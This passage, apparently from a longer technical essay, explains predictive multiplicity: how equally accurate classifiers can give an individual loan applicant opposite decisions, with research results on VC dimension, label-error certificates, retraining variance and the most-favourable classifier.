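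A nearest-neighbour classifier can be just as rigid when it stores few records. Gunn and Kuncheva (2019) note in *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* that a k = 1 classifier with two stored records in the plane has a straight-line boundary. With three records, the boundary is a wedge or a pair of parallel lines. It takes many records to carve out small regions in the middle of the data.

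A decision tree without a depth limit can keep splitting until each applicant with a distinct file has a separate leaf, the end point that determines the decision. If the leaf labels are free, the tree can then produce any labelling. The seven-level limit mentioned earlier allows at most 2⁷ = 128 leaves, which is still enough to separate everyone in a validation set of 100 if their incomes all differ, because the tree can sort them by income and halve the list seven times. On the 4,885 validation cases of the Adult data, the same tree would have at least 38 people per leaf on average. It could still isolate a few people, since two splits on income can enclose a narrow band, but not everyone. Requiring a minimum number of training records in each leaf would address the problem more directly, much as a minimum k does.

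### VC dimension

Sokol and colleagues mention the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension as one way to measure a family's flexibility. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points with two classes, some member of the family reproduces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers on d features have VC dimension d + 1.

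The table applies the definition to the lender's data, with 20 features and 4,001 records that all have different files.

| Family | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 21 |
| k = 1, everything fixed | 0 |
| k = 1, only the labels of the records open | 4,001 |
| k = 1, labels and files of the 4,001 records open | at least 80,002 |
| Any fixed k, any number of records with any labels | infinite |

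The fourth row uses a lower bound that Gunn and Kuncheva derive, dm + 2 − d for m stored records. The measure captures how much freedom each open setting adds. However, when the data are unrestricted, the dimension is infinite for both k = 1 and k = 43, even though reversing a clear-cut decision takes one changed label with k = 1 and 22 with k = 43.

A family also needs to shatter only one set of a given size to have at least that dimension, and that set may look nothing like the lender's applicants. Gunn and Kuncheva correct a published claim, cited more than 50 times, that the dimension of a k = 1 classifier with m stored records is m. The claim was based on one set of m + 1 points that the family could not shatter, which does not rule out shattering another set of that size. A low dimension does not guarantee agreement either. In the earlier example of 100 points on the corners of a square,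 straight lines had an ambiguity of 100%.

von Luxburg and Schölkopf add that the measure ignores how the data are distributed, so guarantees based on it are often loose. It also ignores how a classifier is chosen. A method that picks the member of a family with the fewest training errors is certain to approach the family's best error rate, for every possible distribution, only if the VC dimension is finite. Nearest neighbours doesn't choose its classifier that way, and Stone's theorem holds despite the infinite dimension.

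### Predictions that survive wrong labels

For a particular applicant, a more useful measure is how many training labels could be corrected without changing the prediction. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, assume that up to n unknown training labels are wrong, perhaps because of past discrimination. They try to prove that a person's prediction would stay the same after any correction of up to n labels.

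Developers usually choose k by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, so wrong labels can affect k itself. The method therefore first finds every value of k that some correction could have made the winner. For each of these it then checks the vote. With two possible labels, the prediction is safe if

votes against < votes for − 2n.

The factor of 2 appears because each changed label moves a vote from one side to the other. With 43 unanimous neighbours, the condition holds up to n = 21, which agrees with the count of 22 above.

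| Data set | Records | Labels that may be wrong | Predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Student | 649 | 1 | 60.0% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% |
| COMPAS | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Default | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the method sometimes fails to certify a safe prediction. On the two smallest data sets, Li and colleagues could check every possible correction. They found that 70.8% of predictions in Student and 50.0% in Salary were safe, so one wrong label among 52 was enough to put half of the Salary predictions in doubt.

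A certificate proves that a person has no rival model among nearest-neighbour classifiers with k chosen by the stated procedure and labels that differ from the recorded ones in at most n places. This is a stricter condition than having no rivals, because it covers models of every accuracy. Some people without a certificate may still have no rival, because the only models that would change their prediction are less accurate than the deployed one.

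Removing records is a weaker form of manipulation than relabelling them. The same three researchers show in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) that if up to n records may be missing, only the k + n nearest matter, because the next nearest record replaces each missing neighbour. Removing 22 records reverses a unanimous vote of 43 neighbours only if the next 22 nearest records all have the opposite label.

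Meyer and colleagues answer the same question exactly for linear classifiers fitted by least squares. Such a classifier scores a person with a weighted sum of the training labels, so they look for the labels that would move that score the most if changed. When 1% of the labels may be wrong, 61.3% of mortgage-approval predictions and 50.7% of income predictions cannot change, so a straight boundary still leaves about half the income predictions open to reversal. The result depends heavily on which labels are in doubt. When 12% of the income labels may be wrong, no prediction is safe if the errors can be anywhere, but more than 60% are safe if only white people's high-income labels can be wrong.

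Such proofs are harder for neural networks because a changed label can affect every weight during training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derives exact certificates for individual predictions, but only for sufficiently wide networks.

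## Disagreement between equally accurate trained networks

The lender could build a network that singles out Ben, but ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it. The argument from flexibility proves only that the family contains such a rival model. Whether ordinary training can produce a rival, and whether it often does, depends on what training does with real data, so researchers test both by training many networks and comparing their predictions. A rival is reachable if the lender's own training procedure has some chance of returning it.

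### Retraining with a new random seed

A random seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs and changed only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which all started from the same earlier training on a much bigger image collection and differed only in the random choices of the final stage. Within each group, the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points. They then tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

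| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Two networks disagree, ImageNet | 16% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two networks disagree, ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |

Two ResNet-50s with practically the same accuracy gave different answers for about one ordinary photograph in six. Ordinary training therefore routinely produces image-recognition networks that are equally accurate but disagree on individual images. The networks also differed on unfamiliar images in ways the usual test did not show. Their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on heavily pixelated photographs as on the originals, and a network's accuracy on the originals was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

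The medical results were less clear. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy within each skin type, but for most skin types chance could explain the variation.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines whether some seeds produce better networks than others, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Some pairs of seeds differed by more than one percentage point in test accuracy. If some seeds were better, networks that did well on one half of the test images should also do well on the other half. The paper concludes that almost all the variation is noise from the limited number of test images.

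Disagreement alone produces such noise. Suppose equally good networks disagree about a share d of n validation applicants, and chance decides independently which network is right about each of them. The standard deviation of their validation accuracy is then √(d / (2n)). If d is 10% and n is the lender's 100 applicants, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. Two networks that score 96% and 98% may therefore be equally good, in which case a narrow tolerance would wrongly exclude the lower-scoring one.

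### Medical images

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes 1,500 networks trained on five sets of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiment used four network designs and trained 50 networks for each combination of design and data set. Every network started from the same ImageNet pretraining, except for a new last layer with random weights. The 50 networks differed only in that layer's starting weights, although training then adjusted the whole network.

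The share of images on which at least two of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. The blood-cell networks were about 99% accurate and were trained on nearly 12,000 images, while the ultrasound networks were about 88% accurate and were trained on 546. Disagreement was concentrated on particular images, so in most of the data sets, most patients would have received the same diagnosis from any of the networks.

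All but two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were equally accurate by the researchers' statistical standard. That standard is easy to meet when the test set is small. The accuracy of one design on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16 percentage points, but with only 156 test images the researchers could not rule out equal quality. They also ran McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image and detects smaller differences. By that test, only 12% of the networks of one design for CT scans were indistinguishable from the one that scored best on the test images. Picking the best of 50 networks after seeing their results exaggerates the gap, but some of the disagreement is probably between networks of unequal quality.

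The group then combined networks into ensembles of two, five or ten that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed and otherwise referred the case to a doctor. Two ensembles generally agreed more often than two single networks, and the diagnoses they gave were more often correct. The main exceptions were some breast-ultrasound ensembles, where agreement fell. Requiring unanimity did not catch mistakes that all the networks shared, which were common on the X-rays.

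Suppose 90% of the networks a hospital could train would classify a patient's tumour as benign and the rest would classify it as malignant. Two networks drawn at random would disagree 18% of the time. Two ensembles of five networks, each abstaining unless all five agree, would give opposite diagnoses about once in 85,000 comparisons. But each ensemble would give this patient a diagnosis only 59% of the time, and in 48% of comparisons one ensemble would give a diagnosis while the other abstained. Whether the patient sees a doctor would still depend on chance, though this is much less harmful than leaving the diagnosis to chance.

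Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a similar division of work under the EU's AI Act. They read the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole data sets. The provider would retrain the model several times and pass on information about conflicting predictions. The organisation using the system would then decide whether to rely on its output for a given person.

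### Initial weights, data order and dropout

A seed usually determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees small batches of examples. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step to discourage the network from depending too heavily on any of them. The seed usually determines that selection too.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* tests the effects of initial weights, batch order and dropout separately. It uses three data sets of numerical features, including one of spoken letters, and two of images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). For each data set and each of four batch sizes, it trains 100 networks that differ only in initial weights, 100 only in batch order, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three, for a total of 8,000 networks. It then measures ambiguity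 among the networks whose accuracy is within a set margin of the best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where the networks were roughly 86% accurate, but mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, where they were about 93% accurate. Two networks with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of images, so the 50% figure reflects the pooled disagreements of many networks. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, which suggests that a fairly small number of networks accounts for most of the disagreement this kind of sampling can find.

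On the numerical data, changing the initial weights had the largest effect. It produced a wider spread of accuracy than changing batch order or dropout, so fewer networks came close to the best one, but those few disagreed more with one another. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those for initial weights alone. On the images, the effects of the three sources differed much less. The reason is unclear from this experiment, which used one type of network for the numerical data and another for the images.

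The number of rivals the lender finds therefore depends on which random choices it includes in the description of its model family. If it fixes the initial weights and varies only the batch order, it will probably report less ambiguity. But the fixed weights are also a random draw, and the lender has no reason to prefer them to another draw.

### Rivals that retraining misses

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of finding rival networks on six data sets from finance and medicine. The first is to retrain with new seeds. The second is to apply dropout to one trained network, which creates many slightly different networks without further training. The third, adversarial weight perturbation, takes one person at a time and adjusts the trained network's weights to push that person's score towards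 each possible answer, while keeping the average loss within a set limit.

On bank marketing and mammography data, retraining found almost no ambiguity. Dropout found much more at the same tolerance, and the targeted search found the most. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout. These results are the clearest evidence that retraining can miss rival models that exist. Many people in these data sets had a rival model close to the trained network, but training again from a new seed almost never produced one.

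Applying dropout was about 30 to 300 times faster per model than retraining, and more than 1,000 times faster than the targeted search. But it may produce only networks close to the original, and with very large networks it can find less disagreement than retraining does. Hsu and colleagues suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each result.

All three methods sample the equal-performance set, so they underestimate its ambiguity. Suppose the deployed network refuses Ben, but 1% of the networks that the lender's procedure could return would approve him. The probability that a sample includes at least one approving network is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, for 50 networks and 63% for 100. If only one in a thousand would approve him, a sample of 100 includes one only about 10% of the time. If the procedure never produces an approving network, retraining will not reveal one, even if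 the family contains many.

For the same reason, ambiguity figures from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. The 50% for breast ultrasounds comes from 50 networks, and the 50% for CIFAR-10 from up to 100. The average disagreement between two randomly drawn networks avoids this problem, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without pushing it upwards. It is better for judging how often ordinary training changes a decision, whereas ambiguity is closer to measuring whether any equally accurate network that decides differently exists.

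### Different settings

A developer also chooses settings, such as the number of neighbours or the depth of a tree. Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, studied six types of model on 21 data sets. They trained each type with its default settings and with many alternatives, and recorded the largest share of predictions that any one alternative changed. They also recorded the largest improvement in the F1 score, an accuracy measure suited to data in which one outcome is rare.

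| Type of model | Largest share of predictions changed (average) | Best gain in F1 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 4% | 0.010 |
| Decision tree | 14% | 0.011 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 20% | 0.073 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 21% | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 23% | 0.010 |
| XGBoost (trees added in sequence) | 62% | 0.027 |

The low figure for nearest neighbours fits the earlier point that a family in which only k can vary contains few classifiers. The 62% for XGBoost is much weaker evidence of arbitrariness than it seems, because the comparison includes every setting, however inaccurate the resulting model. The change came mainly from a penalty that the researchers raised as high as 1,024, and penalties above 1 also made the model less accurate. A developer who checked validation results would reject many of these models, so they do not count as equally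 accurate alternatives.

Cavus and colleagues show, for several data sets, that models with the same F1 score can differ greatly in how many of the default model's predictions they change. They chose those data sets because the pattern was visible there, so the examples show that it occurs but not how common it is. The study did not include deep networks.

### Chance in the recorded labels

A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying either repays or defaults, and the lender records only what happened. The same borrowers could have had different outcomes, which would have produced different training data and a different model. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) measure the effect on each person as regret, which they define as the variance of that person's predicted probability over repeated draws of the training labels.

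Nobody can rerun the loans, so they simulate it. They fit a model, use its predicted probabilities to draw a new set of outcomes, fit another model to those outcomes, and repeat. The variance of the predictions for a person estimates that person's regret. For logistic regression they also derive an approximate formula, which is simple when the data consist of two groups that share no features and everyone within a group has the same file. The regret of each person in a group of n people who each have probability p is about

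p(1 − p) / n.

If p is 80%, the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points in a group of 10,000 people and 6.3 points in a group of 40. Luck in other people's outcomes therefore has more effect on predictions for people with unusual files, who belong to small groups. It also has more effect on predictions for people with nearly even odds.

They applied the method to 13 million American home loans, using boosted decision trees to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, so the prediction would typically move by less than one percentage point. A small minority had far higher regret, up to 0.022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret.

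George and colleagues accept that one can often trivially construct a model that treats a single person differently, but they estimate how far the usual process of collecting data and fitting a model would move that person's prediction. This quantity, regret, does not measure how many equally accurate models would change the person's decision, because the refitted models need not be equally accurate and a shift in probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. The simulation also treats the first model's probabilities as correct. In tests where the true probabilities were known, it usually underestimated regret for a few small groups with rare features, who were among the people most at risk.

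Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, also search directly for influential label changes. They change a few training labels, retrain the network and check whether one person's prediction changes. With 10,000 records there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to change ten labels, too many to try, so they rank the records by two estimates of influence. One comes from a linear model fitted to the same data, and the other measures how similarly the network's units respond to the training record and to the person in question. A successful search proves that ordinary training on slightly different labels reaches the opposite decision. Such a set of labels may still exist if the search fails, whereas the certificates for nearest neighbours can rule one out.

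### Shared mistakes in recidivism prediction

Low accuracy allows models to disagree about individual predictions, but does not guarantee that they will. Prison staff in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compiled data on 17,542 releases and searched for simple linear scoring models that could replace RisCanvi. Each model adds up points for up to 43 features. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative points, so that a worse record never lowers the risk score, and looked for models with small differences in error rates between groups.

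They collected 78 models within one percentage point of the best training result and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly drawn models agreed about a person 91% of the time, which is a version of the measure called self-consistency. About 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78 models, so ambiguity was about 30%. The linear models that Marx and colleagues fitted to COMPAS had an ambiguity of 44% at the same tolerance, though that figure covers the full set of good models rather than a sample.

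Singh and Castillo also prove that average agreement in a large pool of models with average error rate L cannot fall below about 1 − 2L(1 − L). Agreement reaches this minimum when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. Their ordinary scoring models were wrong for roughly 35% of the test group. If the 78 models had a similar error rate, their average agreement could have been as low as 54%.

Agreement was 91% because the models mostly made the same mistakes. With two labels, two models that each err on 35% of people and disagree about 9% must both be wrong about 30.5%. Many people with high-risk records do not reoffend, and no model that sees only those records can identify them. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Despite agreeing so often, they gave quite different numbers of points to the same features. Singh and Castillo suggest that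 their extra requirements may have increased agreement by excluding models that a search for accuracy alone would have kept.

For the contested cases, they propose a lowest-risk policy, which rates a person as unlikely to reoffend if any of the 78 models does. Compared with the ordinary scoring models, it raised accuracy on the test group from 65% to 71%, partly because most people in that group did not reoffend. It also increased the share of actual reoffenders rated as low risk from 17% to 31%.

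### Larger networks

If a flexible family allows any prediction, one might expect larger networks to make more arbitrary ones. Emily Black and colleagues argued that disagreement between equally good models should rise when a more complex model gains accuracy but also has higher variance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tests the effect of size by comparing two versions of the EfficientNet design, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million adjustable weights. The researchers trained 50 networks of each size on each set of images.

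| Images | Accuracy, smaller | Accuracy, larger | Change in share of images on which all 50 agree | Images that switched between full agreement and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
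| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

The larger networks agreed with each other much more often on the two data sets where they were also clearly more accurate. On the others, overall agreement barely changed, although the CT networks became slightly more accurate and agreed slightly less often. Even so, the networks disagreed about a different set of patients. On the X-rays, for example, about one image in twenty switched between full agreement and some disagreement.

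These results are evidence against the claim that more capacity means more arbitrariness, at least for networks that are already large. Even the smaller version has far more adjustable weights than the 223,414 training images in the largest data set, so it can probably fit almost any labels. Making it larger adds little freedom that matters for a few thousand test images. The experiment does not cover the step from a rigid model to a flexible one, where Black and colleagues found more disagreement among deep networks than among linear models.

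Training also uses only a small part of a network's flexibility, because making an exception for Ben's file doesn't reduce training error unless a similar record had an unusual outcome. Networks trained from different seeds therefore tend to learn the same broad patterns and differ mainly on cases that those patterns leave unclear. Two networks can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so this limit falls when larger networks learn the patterns better and make fewer errors.

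Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove a result that points the same way. They consider models that output a number, such as a probability of repayment, and measure disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' outputs. If MSE is a model's average squared error and f̄ is the average of models f₁ and f₂, then

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 · (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(f̄)).

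Averaging two models that disagree cancels some of their errors. If the average is hardly more accurate than the two models, they must have given nearly the same outputs.

Two networks with n units each, placed side by side, form a network with 2n units that can compute their average. The average therefore cannot beat the best network of size 2n. Write R(n) for the lowest error that any network of size n can achieve. If both networks come close to R(n), their disagreement is at most about

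4 · (R(n) − R(2n)).

Suppose the lowest error is 0.100 at the lender's chosen size and 0.099 at twice that size. D is then at most 0.004, so the two networks' probabilities differ by 20 percentage points or more for at most 10% of applicants. The error cannot keep falling by a fixed amount each time the size doubles, so the bound becomes small at some size. The bound can be small even if the remaining error is large, which fits the high agreement among the inaccurate recidivism models.

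The theorem assumes that training finds a network close to the best of its size, which nobody can guarantee for ordinary training. It also limits only the average disagreement. The network that singles out Ben differs from the deployed one only for files within 0.05 of his. If one applicant in a million has such a file, the two networks have almost the same average error and a D close to zero, but they still give Ben opposite decisions.

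## Judging a decision by every equally accurate model

When two equally accurate networks give Ben opposite decisions, he can ask why the lender used the one that refuses him. Sokol and colleagues base a definition of fairness, called cross-model fairness, on that complaint. It compares how all the models in the equal-performance set treat one person, whereas most definitions of algorithmic fairness compare how a single model treats different people or groups.

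### Agreement as a test of fairness

The definition covers decisions with two outcomes, one of which everybody would rather have, such as getting a loan or parole. A model f in the equal-performance set F(a) is fair to a person x if

f(x) = f′(x) for every f′ in F(a).

Of the five applicants in the earlier table, only Ana passes this test, because all four models approve her. Carla fails it because model 2 would refuse her, even though the deployed model approves her. She has no reason to complain, but by this definition the lender has treated her unfairly too. The test does not use the true outcome, so if every model refuses someone who would have repaid, that wrong decision still counts as fair.

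Under this test, a model is fair to Ben if and only if all the models in the set agree about him, so they all pass or all fail. If they disagree, the lender cannot become fair to Ben by switching to another model in the set. It has to describe the family more narrowly, so that the set shrinks, or decide by some rule from outside the set.

The disputable region is the collection of all possible files on which at least two members disagree:

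D = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in F(a) }.

The region's shape depends on the type of model. Straight-line classifiers produce wedges and strips between their lines, while decision trees produce boxes because each question in a tree tests a single feature. With 20 features nobody can map the region completely, so Sokol and colleagues check a finite list of people. This list can differ from the one used to measure accuracy, and it needs no labels because the check only compares predictions. The lender could therefore run the check on this week's applicants, years before knowing who will repay.

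### The most-favourable classifier

One rule from outside the set gives each person the best outcome that any member would give. Writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the most-favourable classifier is

f*(x) = the largest value of f(x) over all f in F(a).

In the five-applicant table, the deployed model approves two people and the most lenient model approves four. The most-favourable classifier approves all five, because each of them is approved by at least one model.

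The most-favourable classifier, which approves anyone approved by at least one member, usually lies outside the family. If the members are straight lines, combining the areas they approve produces a boundary with corners. In a two-dimensional example from Sokol and colleagues, three straight-line classifiers make one error each, and the most-favourable classifier built from them makes two. They call this classifier fair by design, but it doesn't satisfy their own definition, because it disagrees with many members of the set. Its weaker guarantee is that every member would also refuse anyone it refuses.

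Even that guarantee requires knowing every member. They suggest that, in practice, a developer could use a representative sample, such as the models left over from development. But if only 1% of the networks that the lender's training procedure can return would approve Ben, a sample of 50 will probably include none of them, while a sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one. Whether he gets the loan still depends on chance, and now also on how many networks the lender trained.

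The rule also assumes that the good outcome is not scarce. This holds for a lender with enough capital to approve every applicant whom at least one model approves, but not for an employer with one vacancy when different models recommend different applicants.

### A refused applicant builds a rival

Sokol and colleagues imagine that the definition would lead to a contest between lenders and refused applicants. An applicant trains a model that fits the published description of the family, then shows that it is as accurate as the lender's but approves them. The lender tries to leave as few opportunities for such challenges as possible. Sokol and colleagues expect this contest to improve the lender's model over time.

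To take part, the applicant needs the description of the model family and at least some of the training data, which the lender may regard as a trade secret. The data used to measure accuracy can stay private if the lender tests the rival models that applicants submit, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do. Few applicants could manage any of this alone, so the proposal relies on groups that collect complaints or on an oversight body with full access. It cites as one precedent Gender Shades, a research project that exposed accuracy gaps in commercial gender classifiers.

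The moral argument comes from criminal justice. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote, "It is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffers." Sokol and colleagues connect this ratio with the presumption of innocence. A person should get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unconvincing or the vote is not unanimous.

Taken literally, the ratio means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, so a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The court could do this by raising the threshold on a single well-calibrated model, which would give the benefit of the doubt to people whose cases are doubtful. The most-favourable classifier gives it to anyone whom at least one equally accurate model favours, and in a flexible family that includes people whose cases are clear.

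The comparison with a unanimous jury has a similar problem, because the refused applicant may have built the dissenting model to get an approval, whereas a court doesn't select jurors for the verdict they will give. Sokol and colleagues are also uneasy about cases in which an overwhelming majority of models decides against someone. They suggest that the proportion of models on each side and the reasons for their outputs should be taken into account.

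### Recall, specificity and accuracy

Two propositions describe how the most-favourable classifier affects recall, the share of repayers approved, and specificity, the share of defaulters refused.

The first is that the most-favourable classifier's recall is at least as high as every member's, and its specificity is no higher than any member's. It approves everyone whom a given member approves, so it can differ from that member only by approving more people. Each additional person who would have repaid raises recall, and each who would have defaulted lowers specificity. This holds for any family and any list of people.

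Accuracy rises if more of the additional approvals go to repayers than to defaulters, and falls if fewer do. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, suppose model A's two errors are refusing applicant 8 and approving applicant 60.

| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Models B and C | 96% | 100% | 98% |
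| Most favourable of A, B and C | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Most favourable of every labelling with two errors | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The rule works well with three models. Whenever one model wrongly refuses an applicant who would repay, another approves them, and the only drawback is the loan to applicant 60. But with a fully flexible family, the rule no longer distinguishes between applicants.

The second proposition is that if, for every person, some model in the set gives the good outcome, then the most-favourable classifier gives it to everybody, so recall is 100% and specificity is 0%. Of the 4,950 labellings with two errors, 99 are wrong about any given defaulter and therefore approve that person, while thousands approve any given repayer. A lender using the most-favourable classifier therefore lends to all 100 applicants.

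For people on the validation list, this requires the set to allow at least one error, specifically a wrong approval. If the lender demands 100% accuracy, the most-favourable classifier matches every recorded outcome on the list. But perfectly accurate models in a flexible family can still disagree about new applicants, so this classifier would score 100% in testing and then approve every applicant whose file differs from those on the list.

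An audit for cross-model fairness fails in a similar way. With two errors allowed, it finds that the lender has treated all 100 applicants unfairly, including an approved applicant with a spotless record and a refused applicant with three unpaid loans. This finding follows entirely from the error allowance and the family's full flexibility, so it would be the same whatever the applications contained.

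Sokol and colleagues accept this, and warn that an under-specified family could undermine their definition by letting an excessive number of people claim unfair treatment. They propose restricting the family first, and using the most favourable classifier only if the restrictions still leave real alternatives.

### Models that people had already trained

Sokol and colleagues examined how close ordinary models come to this extreme, using OpenML, a public repository where people upload machine-learning experiments. They wanted models from normal work because researchers who build models to study disagreement may produce more of it than practitioners would. For each of three data sets, they took every recorded run of the best-performing procedure. Each run had split the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that part.

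| Data set | Type of model | Runs | People in one test part | Distinct accuracy levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | Boosted decision trees | 442 | 69 | 12 |
| German Credit | Random forest | 102,306 | 100 | 26 |
| Adult | AdaBoost (trees added in sequence) | 411 | 4,885 | 185 |

For Credit Approval and German Credit, all the models at the highest accuracy level made identical predictions in the test part examined most closely. Models disagreed just below that level. For Credit Approval, the 36 models with 93% accuracy produced 12 different sets of predictions. For Adult, the 25 most accurate models fell into 16 accuracy levels, and 586 of the 4,885 people received conflicting predictions even from models at the same level.

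Ambiguity rose steeply as accuracy declined and peaked at 40% to 90%, depending on the data set. The peaks occur among models less accurate than others already available, so they overstate the problem for a careful developer but matter more for one who doesn't know that a better model exists. Ambiguity also stayed near its peak across many accuracy levels, so a developer could improve a mediocre model several times without reducing the share of people for whom equally accurate models give different predictions.

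Sokol and colleagues then built the most-favourable classifier for each accuracy level. It was almost always less accurate than the models it combined, by up to 15%. The exception was the German Credit data set, where 70% of people have the favourable outcome, so a rule that approves everyone is 70% accurate. The most-favourable classifier moves decisions towards that rule, so it was more accurate than models below 70% accuracy and less accurate than models above it.

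The accuracy losses on Adult show that these models are far from fully flexible. Only about 24% of people in that data set have the preferred label, a high income, so approving everyone would be 24% accurate and predicting a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate. A useful model has to beat 76%, so it would lose more than 50 percentage points if the most-favourable classifier approved everybody. The observed losses were much smaller. With real collections of models, the most-favourable classifier loses considerable accuracy but does not reach the extreme case in the second proposition.

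### From a rival model to an arbitrary choice

Ben argues first that the lender's choice of model was arbitrary, because an equally accurate model would have approved him, and then that the lender wronged him by choosing arbitrarily.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, explain why the first step is persuasive. Developers used to justify a model by its accuracy, assuming that one model was the most accurate and that maximising accuracy would find it. If several models tie, the lender can cite accuracy to explain why it rejected worse models, but not why it chose this one over Ben's. Black and colleagues hold that a model that reverses a given person's prediction always exists in theory, but that whether anyone could reasonably find it depends on the developer's choices and on the person.

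They also distinguish an arbitrary choice, which someone makes without thought and perhaps without knowing there was anything to choose, from a random one, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. On this definition, arbitrariness depends on how the lender chose, so the existence of a rival model cannot establish it. A lender that trains one network with the default settings and deploys it has chosen arbitrarily even in Ana's case, although every model approves her.

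How Ben obtained his rival network therefore matters. If the lender's own procedure produces it from another random seed, the lender has no reason to prefer its own network, and the charge of arbitrariness is hard to answer. If Ben added 41 units that respond only to files like his, the lender can fairly answer that his network makes an exception for him that nothing in the data supports. Both rivals are equally accurate, and the definition of cross-model fairness doesn't distinguish between them.

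A dispute about credit scores shows how hard it is to infer carelessness from disagreement. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. They take this as evidence that many of the assessments are arbitrary. Black and colleagues point out that if the bureaus have similar information and skill, much of the divergence probably comes from equally accurate models, so careful bureaus could disagree about as much as careless ones.

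A similar complaint can arise even when the models agree on the decision. Suppose two models both refuse Ben. The first would approve him if he earned $10,000 more, while the second relies mainly on his age. If the lender uses the second, Ben could reasonably ask why it chose the model that leaves him no way to improve his chances. Black and colleagues regard this as the same loss of justification, but a test that compares only decisions would not detect it.

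They propose that developers list their requirements for a model besides accuracy, justify each one, and consider only the models that meet them all. They also describe three ways of deciding when several models remain, which will usually be the case. The table compares these with the most-favourable classifier for a case in which 30% of the remaining models would approve Ben.

| Rule | Result for Ben | Suggested use |
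|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the models | Refusal | A central authority that must be consistent, such as a government |
| A new random model for each decision | 30% chance of approval each time | Frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show |
| One random model for all decisions | 30% chance that the lender adopts a model that approves him | Independent private firms, such as lenders or employers |
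| Most-favourable classifier | Approval | A fallback when restrictions leave real alternatives |

The first three rules make the choice deliberate, so it is no longer arbitrary as Black and colleagues define the term. But the other equally accurate models still exist. The lender may refuse Ben under a rule it can defend and still treat him unfairly by the standard of cross-model fairness.

### From an arbitrary choice to a wrong

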